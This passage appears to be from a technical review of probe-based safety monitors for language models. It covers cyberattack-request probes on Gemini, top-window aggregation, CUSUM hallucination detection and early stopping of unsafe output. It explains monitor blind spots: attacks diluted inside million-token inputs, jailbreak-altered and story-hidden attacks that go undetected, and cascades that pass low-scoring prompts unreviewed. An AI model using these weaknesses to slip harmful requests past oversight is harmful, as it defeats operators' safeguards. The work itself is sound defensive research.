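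Most of the improvement comes from Bio-Conv, an in-house test set in which both the harmful and the harmless conversations involve biology. The other test set combines harmful exchanges with ordinary chats from WildChat, which are easy to tell apart. On Qwen3, the full method gained 7 points on the WildChat set, and the averages imply a gain of about 32 on Bio-Conv. On Gemma, the corresponding gains were 1 and 27. This difference would be expected if the old rule relied on vocabulary, because vocabulary doesn't separate harmful from harmless conversations in Bio-Conv.

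But a softmax probe that judges the finished conversation, without windows, scored 73.1 on Bio-Conv with Gemma, close to the new method's 74.0. So softmax weighting can't be the whole problem on that model. On Llama, the same probe scored 53.5 against the new method's 68.3.

For chemistry, He and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic questions and tested them mostly against harmless exam questions, textbook material and chats. The full method beat Anthropic's loss by 2.8 points on both Llama and Qwen3 and by 1.7 on Gemma. Elsewhere in the paper they report gains of 4.0 points on Llama and 7.9 on Qwen3, which the ablation doesn't support. The penalty accounted for at most 0.7 points of the gain, and scores on Llama varied by more than 2 points between runs.

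Changing the probe's input made a bigger difference there. He and colleagues gave the probe what each layer's feed-forward part adds to the running total $h_\ell$ from the first section, instead of the total itself. On the chemistry sets this raised the score by 12.0 points on Llama, 6.6 on Qwen3 and 10.9 on Gemma. An engineer with time for one experiment should probably try this change before a new aggregation rule.

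In chemistry, the new method stayed about 3 points ahead of Anthropic's loss as model size increased. Anthropic's loss scored 73.5, 75.4 and 77.0 on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

### Where the top-eight rule loses

The new method does worse on some datasets. On ChemPile, a collection of chemistry texts, Anthropic's loss beat it on all three models by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The new method beat Anthropic's loss by about 1 point or less on average on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, but trailed it by 5 to 6 points on medical transcriptions. The plain mean of the token scores did better still on those transcriptions, at 93.3 against 81.4 on Gemma. Signs of high stakes are spread throughout a medical record, and a rule that uses only the eight highest-scoring windows ignores most of the text.

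He and colleagues point to length and labels instead. The high-stakes examples average about 300 tokens, a tenth of the length of the weapons-related ones, and the definition of "high-stakes" is broad. Both explanations could be right. A fine-tuned classifier also beat the probe on these sets, 74.0 to 66.5 on Llama, while on biology the two scored about the same.

He and colleagues also tested the vocabulary problem directly. They took 64 alarming biological terms and had Claude Sonnet 4 write each into harmless requests, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and questions about word origins. Another model rated the requests for suspiciousness, and they kept the 448 it found clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUC on this set than on the ordinary biology tests, and so did the fine-tuned classifier. The new method beat Anthropic's loss by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, which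 are small gains for a method designed for this kind of error, and another probe did better than both on each model.

Some of the remaining errors come from discussions of a game in which players spread a fictional disease. Most of the probes flagged requests for advice on progressing in the game. Long expert conversations full of technical terms also still cause false alarms. Their suspicious scores come from many separate passages, so requiring several windows to agree would not remove them, even if the windows didn't overlap.

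## Google DeepMind's probes for long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on texts of up to about a million tokens, far longer than those Anthropic's researchers used. Their probes read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests whose answers would help with a cyberattack. The results show how aggregation rules behave as text gets longer, but they are only indirect evidence about long generated answers, because the probes score the model's input and not its output.

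### Short training prompts, million-token tests

The probes use hidden states from one layer, halfway through the model. In all but the linear probes, a network with two layers of 100 units first turns each hidden state into a shorter vector $y_t$. The training set had only 3,175 examples, made up of 1,928 short attack prompts (fewer than 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations in which an attack builds up over several turns.

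To build long harmless prompts, Kramár and colleagues took ordinary coding requests, had Gemini name related code repositories, and put their code before or after the request. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The test had 812 long harmless prompts and apparently 231 long attacks, since the miss rates of the probes trained on short text are all multiples of 1/231.

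They also tested the probes on other differences between training and use, including harmless security questions that resemble attacks (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), multi-turn conversations, attacks altered with known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had hidden in a story.

Each probe's threshold is the one that minimises a weighted error on validation data, which contain only short prompts. Flagging ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, missing an attack 5 and flagging a harmless security question 2. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and ordinary users should almost never trigger an alarm. They summarise the test results with the same weights, and their figures fit the formula

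$$E = \frac{50\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + 2\,F_{\text{security}} + 5\,M}{57},$$

where $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the plain average of two false positive rates, one for short and one for long ordinary prompts. $F_{\text{security}}$ is the same average for single-turn and multi-turn security questions, and $M$ is the average miss rate over five kinds of attack. One extra percentage point of false alarms on long harmless prompts raises $E$ by 0.44 points, but an extra point of missed long attacks raises it by only 0.018. A probe could miss every long attack and lose less than 2 points.

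### What extra tokens do to a softmax average

Suppose an attention probe gives each of a request's ten tokens an attention score of 6, and each token of the code around it a score of 0. Each request token then has a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$ before normalisation, and each code token a weight of 1. With $n$ tokens of code, the average is

$$A_n = \frac{4{,}034\,v_{\text{request}} + n\,v_{\text{code}}}{4{,}034 + n}.$$

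In an attack, let the request tokens have the value +4 and the code tokens −2. In a harmless prompt, let the request tokens have the value −4 and the code tokens +0.5, because code that handles passwords might look mildly suspicious.

| Tokens of code | Attack, softmax average | Harmless prompt, softmax average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.81 | −3.11 |
| 10,000 | −0.28 | −0.79 |
| 100,000 | −1.77 | 0.33 |
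| 900,000 | −1.97 | 0.48 |

At 900,000 tokens, the code gets 99.6% of the weight, although each of its tokens gets almost none. The average is now close to the code's value, and the harmless prompt scores higher than the attack. With a threshold of 0, the probe misses the attack and raises a false alarm on the harmless prompt. A real probe makes one error or the other, depending on the values it gives to ordinary text.

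The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 87.9% of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts. This contradicts their statement that softmax weighting overtriggers (raises too many false alarms) on long inputs. Overtriggering did occur when the heads were trained with softmax weights and then read with a hard maximum, which flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

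*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this dilution is unavoidable if attention scores stay within a fixed range, because each token's weight must then shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. In the example, the gap between the two attention scores would have to grow by $\ln 900$, from 6 to 12.8, to keep the average at 900,000 tokens the same as at 1,000. Short training prompts never require such a large gap.

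Lowering the temperature as the input grows has the same effect as widening the gap. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports this for a task on tables of cards. The best temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and the best temperature for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

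A system can also update the softmax average one token at a time, as Kramár and colleagues show. For each head it stores only the current average and the logarithm of the total weight $Z$. When a token with attention score $s$ and value $v$ arrives,

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(v - A_{\text{old}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{s}}{Z_{\text{old}} + e^{s}}.$$

With the numbers above, the first harmful token moves the average 3.9% of the way towards its own value after 10,000 tokens of code, and 0.04% of the way after 900,000.

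### MultiMax: one maximum per head

Kramár and colleagues' first remedy, MultiMax, drops the weights and keeps only the highest value in each head:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

Each head $h$ has its own vector $v_h$, so different heads can take their maxima from different tokens, much as in Fujikawa and Sato's detector. In the example, the attack scores 4 and the harmless prompt 0.5 at every length, so any threshold between them works. *Speculative Probing* (2026), which uses MultiMax as its baseline for production-style probes, gives the same reason for the design, that one salient token can trigger a head no matter how much irrelevant text surrounds it.

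A single stray token can also trigger a head, and longer texts contain more stray tokens. Summing over heads makes this worse. If a head's values on harmless text were independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum would rise from about 3.2 at 1,000 tokens to about 4.8 at 900,000. That would add roughly 16 to the sum over 10 heads and 32 over 20, while the threshold, set on short prompts, would stay the same. In the tests, MultiMax flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts with the default number of heads and 82% with 20. Its results also varied widely between training runs, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

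The hard maximum removes dilution, but it can't correct errors in the scores. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes the same limit in networks trained on sets of at most 16 items. Their scores still have small errors, and among thousands of items those errors are larger than the differences between neighbouring scores.

### Attention inside a ten-token window

The second remedy combines attention with the max of rolling means from McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. For a window of $w = 10$ tokens ending at token $t$, each head computes

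$$\bar v_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the token's softmax weight and $v_j$ its value, and then keeps the highest window. The softmax normalises over the whole text, but that common factor cancels in the fraction, so tokens outside the window can't dilute it.

The weights also affect how well the window protects against a stray token. Suppose one token has the value +4 and its nine neighbours have −2. If all ten have equal attention scores, the window averages −1.4, whereas MultiMax would return 4. If the stray token's attention score is 3 higher than its neighbours', the window's weighted average is 2.1. The window therefore helps most when the head has learned to give the stray token a low attention score. Anthropic's 16-token windows weight all tokens equally, so they don't depend on attention scores.

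### Error rates at the chosen thresholds

Several probes use one rule in training and another at inference. The moving-average baseline is a linear probe that learns from the mean of its token scores but uses the highest moving average at inference. The rolling probe uses its windows in training, and at inference Kramár and colleagues use either the same windows or MultiMax.

| Probe | Rule in training | Rule at inference | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Test error $E$ |
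|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | Mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.18% |
| Linear | Mean | Highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention | Softmax | Softmax | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Softmax | MultiMax | 44.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | Windows | Windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
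| Rolling attention | Windows | MultiMax | 1.9% | 1.7% | 8.1% | 2.50% |

The mean and the softmax average miss long attacks, and the maximum and the moving average raise false alarms on long harmless text. Only the rolling probe keeps both kinds of error low.

The table lists the best of 100 training runs for each probe, chosen on validation data. The version read with MultiMax has the lowest error, but its median run had an error of 3.1%, compared with 2.7% for the version read with windows. Kramár and colleagues picked the windowed version for their further experiments because its results varied less.

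They repeated the selection on resampled runs. The windowed probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time but was indistinguishable from the version read with MultiMax. The resampling accounts for variation between training runs but not for the small number of test prompts, where a 3.0% miss rate means 7 missed attacks out of 231.

The linear baselines may be weaker than they need to be. On nine public data sets, with Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, the linear probe from the same training pipeline had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for much larger probes. Better training would probably not help the mean much, because averaging over a million tokens dilutes the signal, but it could have improved the moving average.

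### How much the thresholds matter

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. They report both versions. With a weight of 1, the ordinary attention probe and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a test error of 0.94%, but the probe missed 92% of long attacks and Gemini missed 13%. A weighted error can therefore hide a very high miss rate on one kind of input, so the separate rates are more informative.

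Some of the overtriggering also depends on the threshold. For softmax-trained heads scored with MultiMax, the stricter setting cut false alarms on long harmless prompts from 44% to 3.8%. Misses rose only from 0 to 2.2% on long attacks, but from 8% to 24% on short ones. The two settings may also have picked different training runs. Still, the hard maximum separated long attacks from long harmless text quite well, which would have been clear with a threshold calibrated on long text.

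No rule did best on every test. The windowed rolling probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks hidden in stories. The moving-average probe missed only 5% and 14%, respectively, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The training data included 41 multi-turn attacks, so weak results on multi-turn conversations are unsurprising. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a better architecture handles long inputs, but that broad robustness also needs varied training data.

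### Pairing the probe with a prompted model

The main alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the prompt and answers whether it is an attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest test error of any single method, 2.04%. Prompted models also have trouble with long inputs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues combine the probe and the language model using two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to the language model. They then shift prompts to the probe from the two ends of its score range, always from the end where this adds the least error per language model call avoided.

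Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The share of prompts sent to Flash at the best setting is 8% in one passage of the paper and about 3% in another. Sending more raises the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. At every level of cost, the probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars overlap at most settings, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings using the test data, so the reduction in error is less certain than the cost saving.

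This cascade relies on the probe more than Anthropic's, in which a high probe score leads only to a second check. Both systems accept low-scoring prompts without further review, so neither can correct for dilution. The attack in the worked example scores −1.97 at 900,000 tokens, about the same as plain code, and would not reach the second model.

### Better architecture or longer training data

Kramár and colleagues argue that changing the probe's architecture can solve the length problem without long training data. They tested this by training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts as well.

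| Probe | Training prompts | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Test error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Short | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention with windows | Short | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | Short | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.53% |

Training the softmax average on long texts removed nearly all its misses, so with such training it can handle inputs of a million tokens. The long texts also made training 22 times as expensive. The hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of the training hardware, so the team had to build a pipeline to move them in and out. The rolling probe achieved 0.89 of the 1.15 points of improvement when trained only on short prompts.

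The comparison between the long-trained probe and the rolling probe is imprecise because a different member of the team evaluated the long-trained one. It was apparently tested on different examples, since its error rates on long prompts are not multiples of 1/231 or 1/812. The significance tests do not include it, and the 0.26-point gap between the two probes could be noise.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Here it started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early one was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final one keeps each head's lowest value as well as its highest, so a single strongly reassuring token can also affect the result. The probes trained only on short prompts, but the search needed long ones too, because its scores included errors on them.

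The evidence that the rolling probe works on long text comes from long, labelled test prompts, so an operator who skips training on long prompts still has to collect labelled ones to check the probe and set its threshold. Kramár and colleagues didn't train the rolling probe on long data, so nobody knows whether combining the two remedies works better than using either alone.

The window reduces performance only slightly when training and test data are similar. On the public data sets, the rolling probe's median AUC was 0.979, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary attention probe.

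There is less evidence from generated text. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a softmax attention probe on tokens generated by six models. The probe did substantially worse on long completions, and balancing the classes or regularising more strongly only partly narrowed the gap. The paper's explanation is that when harmful examples are rare, training puts little pressure on the probe to attend to the right tokens.

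Generated answers are also usually much shorter than these prompts, and those in Fujikawa and Sato's tests had at most 1,024 tokens. Whether a softmax average fails at that length depends on how much higher the attention scores are for the evidence than for the other tokens. In the worked example with 1,000 tokens of code, the attack scores 2.81 when the gap between attention scores is 6. With a gap of 3 it scores −1.0, so a probe with a threshold of 0 would miss it.

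## How many tokens pass before an alarm

A probe on the user's input can process all of it before the model answers, but a monitor on generated text has to flag errors while the text is still appearing, so the user may read an error before the alarm. The detection delay is the number of tokens between the start of an error and the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but raises more false alarms, so a delay figure is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

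In the Anthropic example, harmless tokens scored −3, harmful ones scored +2, and a 16-token average passed the threshold of 0 only at the tenth harmful token. A threshold of −2.3 would raise the alarm at the third. One stray token at +6 in a harmless answer would not trigger it, because the average would rise only to −2.44, but two in the same window would raise the average to −1.88 and stop the answer.

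### Adding evidence and resetting at zero

A June 2026 preprint by Itkin applies quickest change detection, a theory used in quality control, to hallucination in language models. The theory is about quickly detecting a change that occurs at an unknown time in a stream of measurements, while avoiding false alarms. Here, the change is the first hallucinated token.

The classic rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each token provides some evidence $x_t$, which is positive if the token looks hallucinated and negative if it looks sound. Ideally, $x_t$ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the token's features are in hallucinated text than in sound text. The rule adds up the evidence, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$:

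$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \geq h.$$

We can run six tokens of the ferry sentence through it. The unsupported phrase starts at "forty". Each token's evidence is the logit of its raw score, and the threshold is 4.6.

| Token | Raw score | Evidence | Sum without reset | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| carries | 0.2 | −1.39 | −3.58 | 0 |
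| forty | 0.9 | 2.20 | −1.39 | 2.20 |
| cars | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.00 | 3.58 |
| and | 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 2.74 |
| sixty | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.35 | 4.93 |

The alarm comes at "sixty", three tokens after the error began. The dip at "and" lowers the total but doesn't bring it back to zero. Without the reset, the two sound tokens at the start would have brought the total to −3.58, and it would have reached 1.35 at "sixty", too low for an alarm. After 100 sound tokens at −2.2 each, the total would be −220, and no error of realistic length could raise it enough to trigger an alarm.

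Unlike a rolling mean, a CUSUM has no fixed window length, so it can catch a short, strong error or a long, weak one. But a single stray token with evidence of 5 sets it off, and so does a slow drift. If an answer's topic or style made its sound tokens average +0.1, the total would reach the alarm threshold of 4.6 after about 46 tokens.

Itkin subtracts a reference value from each logit to keep sound text below zero. The value is halfway between the average logit for sound tokens and the average for hallucinated ones, and it is the same for every answer. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue that reads hidden states during generation, instead checks whether the states have moved away from safe behaviour for the same kind of prompt. A reference that depends on the kind of prompt would reduce the drift.

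### Clean tokens between false alarms

Itkin measures false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of clean tokens between false alarms. He estimates it by joining all the error-free answers into one stream, running the detector over it and dividing the number of tokens by the number of alarms. If the evidence is an exact log-likelihood ratio, the average run length is roughly $e^h$ at threshold $h$, so the threshold of 4.6 gives about 100 clean tokens per false alarm, or a false-alarm rate of about 1% per token.

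A 1% false-alarm rate per answer is much stricter than a 1% rate per token, because every token is another chance of a false alarm. For a 120-token answer, it allows only about one false alarm per 12,000 tokens. One false alarm per 100 tokens would interrupt 70% of clean 120-token answers if the alarms were independent. Alarms that came in bunches would interrupt fewer answers, but few products could tolerate the setting used for the figures below.

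### The shortest possible delay

How quickly could any detector react? The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much evidence one hallucinated token supplies on average, in units called nats. A result by Lorden from 1971 says that, when false alarms are rare, no rule can have an average delay below about

$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D}.$$

Itkin estimates $D$ at 3.5 nats for his features, so at one false alarm per 100 clean tokens the bound is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. At one per 12,000, it is about 2.7 tokens. The bound only roughly doubles when the false alarm rate falls by a factor of 120, because it grows with the logarithm of the run length.

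The estimate of $D$ is rough because it assumes that each feature is normally distributed and independent of the others. A method without these assumptions gives 2.8 nats and a bound of 1.6 tokens. Both estimates also treat neighbouring tokens as independent evidence, which they aren't, so the true minimum is probably higher.

### Measured delays on RAGTruth

Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, of which 943 contain a hallucination. The detectors use the same 33 features per token as his bidirectional network, made up of text statistics, inference scores and log-probabilities, and don't read hidden states. If the inference scores are computed from whole sentences, a live system couldn't compute them at a sentence's first word, and the measured delays are somewhat too short.

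The table gives each detector's average delay in tokens for the errors it caught, with the share of errors it caught in brackets. Every detector's threshold is set to give the same false alarm rate.

| Detector | One false alarm per 50 clean tokens | Per 100 | Per 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score per token (logistic regression) | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear score per token (boosted decision trees) | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
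| Recurrent network, threshold on its score | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lower bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At one false alarm per 100 clean tokens, the fastest detector takes 11.5 tokens to raise an alarm, about nine times the bound. Hallucinated runs in RAGTruth last about 11 tokens on average, so the user would typically see the whole false phrase before the warning.

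Itkin's abstract states that every detector catches under a third of the errors, but the boosted trees caught 40%. If each miss is counted as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. The recurrent detector with CUSUM catches more errors as false alarms get rarer, because an alarm before the error counts as a miss and a looser threshold produces more of these early alarms.

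The recall figures may be weaker than they look, because any alarm after the start of the first error counts as a catch, even one long after the error has ended. Suppose a monitor ignores the text and raises an alarm at each token with a probability of 1%, and the first error begins after 50 tokens in an answer of 126 tokens, the average in this test set. The monitor raises no alarm before the error 61% of the time, and raises one in the remaining 76 tokens 53% of the time. It therefore catches 32% of errors, with an average delay of 33 tokens, or 62 if each miss counts as a delay of 76 tokens. The linear detector does no better, with 31% recall and a delay of 30.8 tokens.

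The recurrent detector does better than random alarms. Its average delay is 11.5 tokens, and counting only the random alarms in the first 25 tokens of the error, to match that delay, gives a recall of 13% against the detector's 24%. These comparisons are rough because real errors start at different places and real false alarms bunch together. A published random baseline would show how much of the recall is luck.

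Missed errors are a bigger problem than late alarms. An operator can make up for a late alarm by holding back the most recent text, but this doesn't help if the alarm never goes off. At 40 tokens per second, a 30-token buffer delays the display by three quarters of a second and lets the system delete an error before anyone sees it, as long as the alarm goes off within those 30 tokens.

### Why a better token score matters most

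The linear detector takes 30.8 tokens to raise an alarm and the recurrent one takes 11.5, which seems to favor following the sequence. Itkin tested this by adding one component at a time.

| Step | Delay afterwards | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score per token | 30.8 | | |
| Nonlinear score instead | 17.9 | 12.9 | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| Add the CUSUM | 13.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 to 7.1 |
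| Recurrent network instead of boosted trees | 11.5 | 1.9 | −1.0 to 4.7 |

Two thirds of the gain comes from scoring individual tokens better. The CUSUM adds about a quarter of the gain, a result that held when Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds. The recurrent network's extra context made no difference he could distinguish from noise.

The comparison is not quite fair, because each detector's average covers only the errors it caught. The boosted trees without a CUSUM took 17.9 tokens on average and caught 40% of errors, while the recurrent detector took 11.5 and caught 24%. If a miss counts as an average delay of more than about 28 tokens, the boosted trees are the better detector. The overall average delay is 56 to 66 tokens, so a typical miss counts as far more than 28.

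The theory explains why the score matters so much. The expected delay of a CUSUM is about $\ln(\text{average run length})/I$, where $I$ is the evidence that the score itself delivers per hallucinated token. For scores that are roughly normal,

$$I \approx \frac{2m^2}{\sigma_0^2},$$

where $m$ is half the distance between the average logits of sound and hallucinated tokens, and $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation on sound tokens. Doubling the separation therefore cuts the delay to a quarter. The ratio $m/\sigma_0$ is 0.41 for the linear score and 0.66 for the recurrent one, which gives $I$ values of 0.34 and 0.87. The measured values are 0.35 and 0.78.

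At 0.78 nats per token, the formula predicts an alarm after 5.9 tokens, about half the observed 11.5. The formula assumes independent scores, but neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. The standard correction for correlation overshoots, predicting about 126 tokens. According to Itkin, this correction holds only over long stretches, and the detector raises its alarm before the correlation has died away. The score captures less than a quarter of the 3.5 nats that the features supposedly carry.

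Itkin tried several ways to close this gap:

- Rescaling the logits changes nothing, because $m$ and $\sigma_0$ grow together.
- Fitting the probabilities to the labels with a flexible curve raised $I$ by only 12%.
- A penalty on the variance of clean scores lowered $\sigma_0$ but lowered $m$ with it, and the delay with misses counted went from 55.4 to 54.9 tokens.
- Five extra samples of each answer, used to see whether the model contradicts itself, added real information to the features, but the retrained detector did no better.

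Part of the problem is that hallucinated and sound tokens differ more in the spread of their features than in the averages. The difference in averages amounts to only 0.40 nats, and a CUSUM on a single score mainly uses the averages. Itkin suggests internal-state probes as one source of better features, but he did not measure their delay, and his linear probes on hidden states, described earlier, separated RAGTruth's hallucinated and sound tokens poorly.

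### The first token of an error

The bound assumes that every token after the start of an error carries the same amount of evidence on average. Snel and Oh found otherwise in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They scored each token in the RAGTruth answers of three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B, which contain between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans per model. The scores came from the model's output probabilities and included entropy, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely.

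For the first token of a span, entropy separated hallucinated from sound tokens with an AUC close to 0.8. For later tokens, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5 for every quantity tested. An invented surname shows why. If ten first syllables are equally likely, the entropy at that point is 2.3 nats. Once the model has picked one, the second syllable may follow with 99% probability, and the entropy drops to 0.06 nats even though the name is still invented.

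If the evidence is concentrated in one token, accumulating scores over the next ten adds mostly noise, and a 16-token average shrinks a single high score to a sixteenth of its value. A threshold on single tokens or a very short window would suit such a signal better. A detector that misses the first token would also find little evidence in the rest of the span, which may be one reason for the low recall in Itkin's tests.

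The AUC of 0.8 may partly reflect the start of a new detail, since the first token of a correct name is also a point where the model has many options. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with sound tokens in general, and in a further check they grouped sound tokens by position from the start of the text. Neither comparison isolates the first tokens of correct names and dates. The AUC for first tokens also varied widely from one response to another.

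Snel and Oh expect hidden states to show the effect more strongly, but they did not test this. A probe could behave differently, because a hidden state can still represent that a name is invented even when the model is certain of the next syllable.

### Rules for stopping unsafe output

Most work on stopping a response midway concerns harmful content. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) trained a small nonlinear probe on layer 21 of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, labeled each response as a whole. The probe runs inside the software that generates the text and takes at most 0.6 milliseconds per reading.

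The decision to stop has two parts. A score rule combines the token logits so far, for example by taking the highest of the last ten. A trigger rule then compares this running score with a threshold to decide when to stop. The table applies five trigger rules to the made-up running scores 2.5, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5, 2.2, 2.4 and 4.0, with a threshold of 2.

| Trigger rule | When it stops the response | Example setting | Stops at token |
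|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | At the first score above the threshold | | 1 |
| Budget | When the total excess above the threshold reaches a limit | 1.5 | 3 |
| Cumulative | After a number of scores above the threshold, anywhere | 3 | 5 |
| Consecutive | After a number of such scores in a row | 2 | 6 |
| Decay | When a counter that rises with each high score and falls with each low one reaches a limit | Up 1, down 1, limit 3 | 7 |

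The order depends on the settings, and a different limit could reverse it. Obeso and colleagues used the instant rule on SimpleQA, where it also removed about half of the correct answers. The decay rule is close to a CUSUM because its counter falls during harmless text.

To compare the rules, Shu and colleagues recorded the probe's scores for every response once, then replayed them through about 20,000 combinations of score rule, trigger rule and thresholds. They kept the combination with the highest F1 for each data set. They don't report F1 separately for each trigger rule, so readers can't tell how much the trigger contributed. If they tuned and tested on the same responses, the best combination also looks better than it would on new ones.

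Their recommended setting reads the probe at every second token, takes the highest logit among the last ten, and stops the response once 20 of these maximums have exceeded 2, consecutively or not. The earliest possible alarm comes at about the 40th token. If "the last ten" means ten readings, one high reading keeps the maximum above 2 for ten readings, so just two isolated high readings are enough to stop the response. The count never goes down, so it can build towards 20 over a long harmless answer.

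On the paper's own Chinese data set, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe responses within the first 20% of their tokens. Measured against Qwen3Guard's verdicts, its F1 was 0.90 on this set and 0.75 on the English set BeaverTails. Measured against human labels on 1,000 BeaverTails responses, half of them unsafe, the probe had a recall of 35% and a precision of 93% at its default threshold. With a tuned threshold, recall was 79% and precision 80%, and the probe flagged about 20% of the safe responses. Two versions of Qwen3Guard had an F1 of about 0.85, against 0.795 for the tuned probe.

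How often a system reads the probe also matters. Reading every second token changed F1 by less than one point and raised precision. Reading every fifth token lowered F1 by a further 2 to 6 points, and reading every hundredth token reduced recall to between 19% and 27%. If the system takes a reading every ten tokens, a five-token passage has a 50% chance of containing one. If the signal appears only on the first token of an error, reading every second token would miss half of the errors.

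Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, report similarly early detection with a monitor trained on both response and token labels. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) was above 0.95 after it had seen an average of 18% of the tokens.

These percentages are measured from the start of the response, not from the start of the harmful text. A response to a harmful request often turns harmful in its first sentences, and the prompt alone may give it away, so a monitor can stop it after 18% of the text without locating where the harm begins. A false date in the sixth paragraph has no such early signs. In a 500-token response, 18% is also 90 tokens, which is longer than almost any hallucinated span in RAGTruth.

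### Setting the threshold for a whole stream

An operator who stops responses needs to know how many good responses the system will cut off, which an average run length doesn't directly measure. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this for a different task, stopping a reasoning model when its question has no proper answer. Its score is the density of uncertain phrases in the reasoning so far. The method calibrates on answerable questions as in the whole-response calibration described earlier, but uses the highest score each response reaches at any checkpoint. The threshold then controls the chance of wrongly stopping a response at any point.

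The same procedure works for CUSUM and the other trigger rules that compare a running value with a limit. Delays at a threshold set this way would be longer than Itkin's, because his setting allows about 120 times as many false alarms per token as a 1% false-alarm rate per answer does.

### A claim of 1.2 tokens

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, August 2026) reports a much shorter delay than the previous shortest measurement of 11.5 tokens. Its detector reads all of a model's layers for each token and measures how much the hidden state changes direction from one layer to the next. A small network turns this into a probability that the token is hallucinated. On Llama-3-8B, the probability crossed 0.70 within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of an error, and stopping generation at that point saved 18.4 tokens on average.

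A delay of 1.2 tokens is possible, because Itkin's bound of 1.3 tokens applies to his 33 features, and a detector with more informative input could beat it. But Badu does not report how often the same threshold would cut off a correct answer, and notes that anyone who uses the score as a stopping rule would still have to monitor false interruptions. The 1.2 tokens also seem to describe only the errors that the score caught, since an error that never crosses the threshold has no delay. The paper's example is the sentence "The capital of France is Zurich", where the error is a single word at a predictable place.

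We can roughly estimate the missing figure from the reported precision of 71.8% and recall of 68.4% on tokens of hallucinated entities. If 4.2% of all tokens are hallucinated, as in the RAGTruth test set, then out of 1,000 tokens the detector would correctly flag 28 or 29 of the 42 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag about 11 of the 958 clean ones. That is one false flag per 86 clean tokens, slightly worse than the false alarm rate at which Itkin measured his 11.5 tokens. If those flags were independent, they would stop about three quarters of clean 120-token answers.
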